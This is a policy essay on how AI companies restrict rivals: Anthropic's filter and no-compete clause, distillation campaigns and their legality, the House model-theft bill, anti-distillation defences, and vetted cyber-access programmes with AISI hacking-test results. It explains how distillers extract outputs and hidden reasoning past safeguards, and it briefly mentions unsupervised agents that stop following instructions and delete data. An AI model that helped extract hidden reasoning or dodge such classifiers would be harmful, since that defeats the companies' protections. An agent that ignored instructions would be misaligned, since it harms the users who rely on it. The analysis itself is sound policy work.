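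Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would slow research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. He joked that Fable would turn "a bit dumb" at the AI part of such research. The filter's stated scope is narrower than he feared, since most medical researchers do not build large training systems or design chips. But a filter can easily misclassify a large biological model as a general one, and Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

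Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, finds it "ironic" that AI companies train on public data, claiming fair use, and learn from their customers while forbidding others to train on their models' outputs, according to The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation*. He argues that customers give AI companies not only money but also corrections and ratings that reveal how the customers' businesses work, which the companies can use to build competing products. He calls this the "reverse information paradox".

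The companies' own terms support only part of Nadella's description. OpenAI promises its business customers that it will not use their content to improve its services unless they agree, and Anthropic may not train on what schools submit. Anthropic's consumer terms are much closer to his description, because they let the company train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even then, it may use feedback and material flagged for safety review. Consumers therefore help train a model that they may not use to develop a competing product, while many businesses have contracts that prevent training on their content.

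Nadella has a stronger case on training data. Henderson and Lemley also observe that developers trained on other people's content and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. A developer can reply that a model trained on its outputs competes with it far more directly than a chatbot competes with most websites. That is an argument for protecting an investment and has nothing to do with safety. Nadella also has an interest here, because Microsoft sells the infrastructure that companies would use to keep such learning for themselves.

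### Dependence, control and safety grounds

How much a rival depends on Claude varies with what it is making. A company can train a frontier model without Fable 5, as Anthropic's competitors did before it existed, but the company loses speed and quality. FrontierCode, a test Cognition built from real software projects, gives a rough idea of how much. On its hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7 percent. A developer sent back to Opus 4.8 thus had a much weaker assistant, though still a better one on this test than OpenAI could offer at the time. The tasks are general programming, so the gap in frontier research may be larger or smaller.

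A coding tool such as Windsurf depends on Claude more directly, because its customers may want that particular model. Anthropic's clause covers both kinds of company, while the Fable 5 filter affects only the kind with the weaker claim to need the model.

Anthropic has nearly complete control over access. It wrote the clause, decides which exceptions to approve, runs the filter and can close an account. A generic firm that couldn't buy from a drug maker's distributors could at least ask the FDA to review its precautions. A company that Anthropic turns away has no such regulator to ask, and the clause sets no standard for it to meet.

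The safety grounds do not support most of the no-compete clause. Fear of powerful models without safeguards cannot justify banning a competing code editor or study app. The safety case for the Fable 5 filter is stronger, because the filter applies to the kind of work Anthropic says it fears. But Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 raises a question about how serious the danger is. Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic's position, since it considered the model too weak to be dangerous in its own hands but strong enough that others should not use it to build models.

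Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic's threshold is very high and a model well below it could still save a rival a lot of time on well-defined tasks. Anthropic also admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. The filter therefore looks like a precaution against a moderate, uncertain danger, and such a precaution needs to be narrow.

A narrower measure that exempts AI developers who show they have adequate safeguards seems possible. Anthropic already checks organisations that want Mythos for biology or security work and gives some of them fewer restrictions. Checking developers would be harder than the FDA's review of a generic maker's testing plan, because a developer would have to reveal confidential research to a competitor. An independent reviewer could solve that problem, but the developer's safeguards would still have to cover a model that did not yet exist.

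According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that its main targets were foreign adversaries. This strengthens the case for a filter, since such users hide who they are and a contract won't stop them, but it weakens the case for applying the filter to an American or British laboratory whose identity Anthropic can verify.

Judged by these three questions, the broad clause is mostly a commercial restriction. The filter has a real safety argument, but Anthropic has not shown that the filter needs to refuse every laboratory.

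### Evidence that would separate safety from pretext

The developer's treatment of its own research is the best evidence already available. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively before the launch, and the system card lists an investigation into a new way of steering models among its internal uses. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow AI development as a whole, but consistent with the narrower fear that less careful developers will catch up. To support the claim that it wants to slow development as a whole, Anthropic would have to accept a limit on its own use, such as a cap on the computing power its researchers may spend running the model on frontier work.

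Testing the narrower reason requires a rival laboratory whose safeguards an independent body has found to be as strong as Anthropic's. If Anthropic still refused it access, the stated reason would no longer explain the refusal, as happened with Celgene once the FDA had accepted Mylan's plans. If Anthropic granted access, the safety reason would become much more believable.

Exceptions to the terms would also help show whether the motive is safety or competition. A university or public laboratory that trains large models but sells nothing poses about the same hazard as a company with the same safeguards. If Anthropic exempted the university but refused the company, competition would be the likelier reason. The same would be true if it exempted a business partner without examining the partner's safeguards. Windsurf lost and regained access depending on who owned it, which is why the commercial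 explanation fits its case so well.

Anthropic could also publish what share of the requests its filter blocks come from frontier laboratories, universities and start-ups, and how many of the blocked requests turn out to be harmless. Changes over time would help to show whether the filter serves safety or competition. Tightening it after tests show that a model has become better at AI research would suggest a safety motive, while tightening it after a competitor releases a strong model, with no change in the test results, would suggest a commercial one.

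The company's internal records would be the most direct evidence, though outsiders would probably see them only through a lawsuit or an investigation. Records made before the launch could show who asked for the filter, whether they discussed particular competitors, and why the company rejected exemptions for laboratories with good safeguards. The Fable 5 card's section on model welfare calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", but the passage explaining their purpose refers to "frontier LLM development". The first phrase may be shorthand for enforcing the no-compete clause, so it proves little.

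## Judging limits on distillation

Anthropic's filter on frontier development targeted rivals who use Claude to help with their research. A rival can also train its own model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but they call it an attack when a competitor does it without permission.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a weaker, usually smaller model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

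A language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablet with", and the teacher gives "water" a probability of 60 percent, "food" 30 percent and "milk" 10 percent. If the student trained on an ordinary text that continued with "water", it would learn only that "water" was right in that place. In distillation it learns to match all three probabilities, so it also picks up that "food" is a reasonable continuation. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy:

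L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. If the student starts with 40, 40 and 20 percent, L is about 0.99. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower L, which reaches its minimum of about 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Customers of a closed model generally receive text, not the full set of probabilities. A rival therefore sends the teacher many prompts that cover the skills it wants, saves the answers, and trains the student to reproduce them. The student learns more if the answers include the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before it replies. In a coding task, for example, the trace supplements the finished code by showing how the teacher found the solution and what it tried and rejected.

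A rival can also use the stronger model as a judge. The student writes its own answers, and the judge scores them against a list of criteria. The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The student can improve this way without imitating the judge's own writing.

None of these methods copies the teacher's weights. Toner told the Senate that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, but nobody can steal a whole model with it. The student's developer still needs its own chips, data and engineers.

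### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's programming and tool-use abilities, while DeepSeek targeted its reasoning and also used it as a judge.

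Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, partly because other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints the same month. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as Computer Weekly reported.

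The White House took up the charge in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Kratsios also described legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of producing open models. In September, three US security agencies accused six named Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but also said that distillation itself was a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

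The most specific accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build the model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, about six weeks earlier. Fable's answers could have improved K3 in the last stages of its training, but six weeks is too short for them to explain most of what K3 can do.

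OpenAI made its own accusation in September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The public evidence about Moonshot therefore consists mostly of statements by its competitors and by a government that wants those competitors to stay ahead. The statements may well be right, since the companies hold the account records, but readers can't tell from them how much K3 gained from distillation.

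### What distillation adds

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained from distillation. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers although it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two. He takes this as a sign that its distillation may have been no more than ordinary industry practice. That is possible, but Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude, and OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had been distilling OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have relied more on those.

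Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the core question is how much distillation benefits Chinese laboratories. Toner argued that it clearly helps them but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, because Chinese researchers are also inventive and have other ways, legal and illegal, to learn what American companies are doing. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a given campaign gains.

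Two experiments by the American companies partly answer the question. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning traces solved 80.4 percent of the problems, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The student with full traces left about 30 percent fewer problems unsolved than the other.

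OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity. It trained two students from the same base model, one on a strong teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Both experiments show that students learn more from full traces than from summaries, so a company that wants to slow its imitators has good reason to hide the traces. Neither measures how much better a student becomes than the same model trained without a teacher, which would require a third model trained with the same computing power on data that no stronger model had written. Anthropic's figures also suggest that rivals can still learn plenty when the traces are hidden, since 71.8 percent is a strong score. *Distillation Defenses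 Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student is trained further.

### Whether safeguards survive the copying

The main safety argument for limiting distillation is that a student model can acquire its teacher's dangerous abilities without the protections around them. Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, which is plausible given how they work. Some are filters outside the model, and a student cannot learn a filter from the answers that pass through it. Others are refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude, which a student could learn if its training examples included them. But a developer that wants a model good at programming has little reason to keep examples in which the teacher declined to help.

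The measurements are much weaker than the argument. Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training, but gives no figure for how much. Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments scored ability, and a high score on a programming test doesn't show whether the student model would help make a weapon.

A fair test of whether distillation removes safeguards would give a model the same harmful requests before and after it trained on a teacher model's answers. It would also need a comparison model trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, because almost any further training can weaken refusals. If compliance rose equally in both models, distillation would not be the cause. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation removes safeguards and whether open-weight models that are already available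 would provide the same dangerous help. If they would, preventing the distillation of one more model would prevent little harm.

The danger is greatest when a developer publishes the student model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies and users can train away its refusals. However, this is an objection to publishing any dangerous model, distilled or not. A laboratory that reached the same abilities through its own research and released the weights would create the same hazard, which a limit on distillation would not prevent.

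Supporters of the limits also value the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, argued that every month without copying by China and other adversaries is a month to build safeguards. This is a serious argument if American companies use the time to build them. Either way, the companies also get another month to sell their models with less competition.

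Anthropic also fears that Chinese laboratories will pass distilled abilities to military and surveillance agencies, and that distillation helps them make up for the advanced chips that American export controls deny them. This argument would still apply if a Chinese laboratory had better safeguards, but it gives Anthropic no reason to refuse a developer in Canada or France.

### The case for letting rivals learn

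Elon Musk acknowledged in court this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", according to Sokhansanj. If Musk is right, a strict ban would forbid what most of the industry does, and a company could choose which offenders to pursue.

Distillation also has many uses that no laboratory objects to. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and Toner noted that the industry largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Acceptance therefore depends on whether the distilled model will compete with the original rather than on how dangerous it might be.

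Small developers gain the most from distillation because good training data is expensive. Suppose a start-up wants 100,000 worked answers of about 2,000 tokens each. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the answers would cost about $8,000. Paying experts $50 per answer would cost $5 million. This price difference is also why the company that paid for the original research opposes distillation.

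Sokhansanj fears that without lawful distillation a few companies will dominate AI, because only they have enough computing power and user data. Like Nadella, he objects that these companies themselves trained their models on other people's work. Many writers, artists and media organisations are suing them over it. The companies' own conduct does not excuse anyone who opens accounts under false names.

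Some research on blocking distillation has an openly commercial purpose. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes a way to make a model's output less useful for training a student model, and its conclusion begins with the value of proprietary models and their owners' need to "protect their assets". OpenAI also complained about free-riding on commercial grounds, but its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, presents distillation as a safety issue. A company can sincerely hold both concerns, so the change of emphasis doesn't make the safety concern a pretext.

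### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj tests the word "theft" against each body of law that might support it, and finds that most of them do not.

Copyright protects a model's code, but a distiller never obtains that code. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concluded that someone who reconstructs a model from its behaviour is unlikely to reproduce the original's code. American law does not accept an AI system as an author, and it protects a model's output only where a human has contributed enough. Sokhansanj warns against changing this, since it would let AI companies control what people do with text that the companies did not write. Patents are no better suited to preventing distillation, and the leading laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes theirs.

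Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account, so they hardly qualify. The law also allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it, as long as they don't break another law in the process, according to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026). The closest precedent Sokhansanj found is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website. But that case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

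Toner was less sure, and suggested that a developer who used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring trade secrets improperly. Events have since strengthened the companies' position. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. Two months later OpenAI reported a campaign that had tried to obtain it. OpenAI withholds hidden reasoning and spends money to protect it, so it looks much more like a trade secret than an ordinary answer does. A court would still have to decide whether text that a model writes in response to a customer's request can be the company's trade secret.

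Distillers often break the terms of service, but breaking a contract is not theft, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, does not normally make it a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the Act as banning people from entering parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, but not from using information they have permission to access for a forbidden purpose.

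Someone who returns under a false identity after a company has closed their account is in a weaker legal position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Just Security also considers computer fraud a more direct fit than trade secret theft, though it doubts that American prosecutors could enforce an indictment against people in China. The deception used to get access is therefore the clearest legal wrong. A developer who pays for an account in its own name and trains on the answers may owe damages for breach of contract, if a court enforces the clause forbidding this.

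### The House bill on model theft

Congress may erase that distinction for foreign companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would have the government identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and report them to Congress. Sokhansanj says the proposal also includes sanctions. According to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

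The version introduced in April defines an extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, in any one of three circumstances:

- The user gets around access controls, which include contractual controls.
- The user relies on fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- The user breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

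Any one of these is enough, so the definition covers honest customers as well as fraudulent ones. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens an OpenAI account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a competing translation model on the answers. Because this breaks OpenAI's no-compete clause, it would count as an extraction attack. The start-up would also be an "entity of concern", a label the April text applies to any foreign company that attempts such an attack. The label would not apply to an American start-up that did the same thing.

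An AI company could also widen the law's reach by rewriting its terms, since the bill exempts training that complies with them but not training that breaks them. The bill would put federal penalties behind clauses that American courts may decline to enforce between private companies. Some experts have objected to this reliance on terms of service, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service. They want the law to apply only to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, but would leave OpenAI's quarrel with the Canadian start-up as a contract dispute. The experts also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the government's list. Without that summary, the list might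 depend too much on what AI companies choose to disclose.

A second, milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the government's standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan proposed it in October. Johnson noted that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-model developers depend on. Just Security recommends that the Commerce Department use its existing powers to restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with stronger sanctions later if they don't stop.

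### The defences of autumn 2026 and what they cost users

The companies have meanwhile made distillation harder by technical means. In October, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that it had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it does not mean that rivals collect 90 percent fewer ordinary answers.

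许 describes three layers of defence. Anthropic restricts what newer API customers can do with the record of Claude's reasoning. It runs classifiers, smaller models that detect and block attempts to extract that reasoning. It imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and charges for the requests it blocks. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts.

OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that simulated attackers in OpenAI's own tests extracted hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0 percent of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2 percent. This is a large improvement against the attacks that OpenAI tried, but real distillers may find attacks that it did not test.

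In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". By October it acknowledged that they had some drawbacks for those customers. Some developers have to update software they built around Claude. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but a business that sends a million requests a month could still have several hundred blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explained that customers can be charged even when Claude returns no answer, so the business could also pay for the blocked requests. Toner had warned in April that measures against distillation would probably catch legitimate users.

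Wrongly closing an account does more damage than blocking a request. OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts that it believes are working together, so a customer it wrongly links to one could lose access altogether.

Andrew O'Shei, a software developer, raises a different objection. Customers increasingly let AI agents work for long periods without supervision, and a strange step in the reasoning is often the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If customers see less of the reasoning, they may notice only after the agent has deleted something. O'Shei admits that the reasoning is not always reliable, and a good summary might still reveal the problem. Even so, a measure that the companies defend on safety grounds makes their models harder for customers to supervise. The companies can still read the full traces, so customers have to rely on them to watch for trouble.

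The policy also costs Anthropic, which said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At Fable 5.2's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $8 million to $40 million, though cheaper models would earn less. The policy is therefore unlikely to be only for show, but a company might accept the same loss just to avoid training its future competitors.

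### Dependence, control and safety grounds, with fraud set apart

A large laboratory can do without a competitor's answers, because it can write its own training problems, hire experts or learn from its own earlier models. How much the Chinese laboratories depend on Claude should become clearer over the next year. If Anthropic really has cut the reasoning they get from Claude by 90 percent or more and they still keep pace, they did not need it much. A small developer of open models probably depends more on distillation because it cannot afford the alternatives, though it may be able to use an open-weight teacher model whose licence allows it.

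The companies now have strong control over a rival's access to full reasoning traces, which exist only on the companies' computers unless someone extracts them. They have less control over access to ordinary answers, which thousands of customers legitimately receive, store and publish.

The safety grounds for limiting distillation are easier to judge separately from the fraud. Any seller may refuse a customer who lies about who they are, so closing fraudulent accounts is justified even if distillation is harmless. But the fraud is not evidence that the rule those customers evaded was a good one. If Mylan had obtained thalidomide with a forged prescription, it would have broken the law, but Celgene would still have had to explain why it refused to sell samples to a company whose precautions the FDA had accepted.

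A useful way to judge a company's limits on distillation is to look at how it treats a rival that applies honestly. Anthropic would refuse a laboratory in China for reasons of national security. The wisdom of that refusal is a foreign policy question, and the laboratory could not reverse the decision by improving its safeguards. For an American or European developer whose identity Anthropic can verify, the remaining safety concern is that the student model will be dangerous and lack safeguards.

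Narrower measures could address much of that concern. A company could withhold its model's answers on hacking and biology but allow training on its answers for translation or customer service. It could also require an independent test of the finished student before release. Such a test is more practical here than for the filter on frontier research, because distillation produces a particular model that a reviewer can examine. Someone could still remove the safeguards from a student with open weights later, and programming skills are hard to separate from hacking skills. But both problems are minor for a closed translation model from a verified developer, and the remaining reasons to refuse are commercial.

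## Judging vetted access to the strongest models

An AI company that can verify its customers can give some of them more access than others, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do in computer security. Their public models refuse many requests about breaking into software, because an answer that helps someone fix a flaw could also help an attacker exploit it. Vetted access lifts some of these limits for approved users. This can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, but it also lets AI companies decide which security firms get the best tools.

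### How approval works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, describes three tiers:

- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can both apply.
- Red Team Access is for authorised attacks that test a system's defences, including writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users.
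- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID. Organisations give their registration details and declare that they have certain security controls, which for the upper two tiers include background checks. To get Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' defences also needs a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

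Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it describes no appeal process.

Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate approval for each service or product. By December, firms could apply to offer services in which their own staff use the model, or defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

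### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that would use the model to find and fix flaws: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

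In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it selects partners on the basis that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to decide whose software to fix first, but it favours companies with the most customers, so a careful start-up with 50,000 users would have little chance of being selected.

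Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing Anthropic programme. Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The named partners did not include OpenAI, Meta, Oracle or Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the security company Liverton Security, Stenberg observed that the first group left out many projects the internet depends on.

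On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with the three tiers. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Newcomers to that tier must go through the joint review with the US government.

### OpenAI's programmes and the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI admitted more users than Anthropic from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with an invitation-only route to its more permissive models, according to the company. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added tiers that individuals and companies could reach by verifying more about themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with the much smaller group that Anthropic admitted.

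OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent under Daybreak Blue and 1.5 percent with its ordinary filters, so a firm that does this kind of work gains almost nothing from Blue.

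OpenAI's rules for applicants are less specific than Anthropic's. The company considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Large firms can meet this last standard more easily than small ones. OpenAI also warned that buying its services did not guarantee access to its specialised model, and it banned approved users from building the model into customer products. In August it relaxed this ban for companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

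By contrast, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, at the Trump administration's request. This was the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 organisations got access, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them, but said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

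The preview restricted the whole model, so companies that wanted it for accounting had to wait along with those that wanted it for hacking. But the wait was short. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

### Evidence that the danger is real

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers have fixed these flaws, so there is evidence for the findings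 beyond Anthropic's own claims.

Independent tests support the company's concern. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute reports that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic by May. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 percent on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and offered verified users a version with fewer limits.

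The institute published its most worrying results on 1 December, after building a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

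Thesis9 also explained that no security team was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The missing defenders and the error are reasons to expect less success against a real company. The missing safeguards are a weaker objection, because approved users get a model with reduced safeguards. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what could go wrong if a criminal passed the vetting. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

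The models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest ones.

Vetting may also slow distillation, since a Chinese laboratory can't easily pose as a bank or a power company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this argument, but points out that one company's limits achieve little if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone.

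### The head start for large companies

Madhavi Singh made the competition case against Glasswing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. She argued that Google could use Mythos to secure products such as its browser, while makers of competing products could not, and that their software would be easier to attack once the model reached the public. CrowdStrike had access while smaller security firms did not, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided whose infrastructure was critical. She also warned that the consortium might violate antitrust law.

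Her prediction for software companies has not come true quite as she expected. The filters on Fable 5, the first public version, kept attackers from getting the tool that Google had used. The greater danger comes from open-weight models, whose users can remove such filters. Just Security cites an AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability in mid-2026.

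On that estimate, attackers could expect an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Glasswing's first members therefore had four to seven months to fix their software. A company outside the group had to wait until 6 October to apply for Mythos through the verification programme, which left it a month at most. It could defend itself with other models in the meantime, but the members had a real advantage.

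Security firms had more to lose, because they sell the kind of work that Mythos does. On 21 August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanning product, Claude Security, and said it was working with partners to put the model into theirs (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Other firms could register their interest. Some, including ArmorCode, were already in the verification programme. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) had reported ArmorCode's admission a week earlier, but the programme then covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

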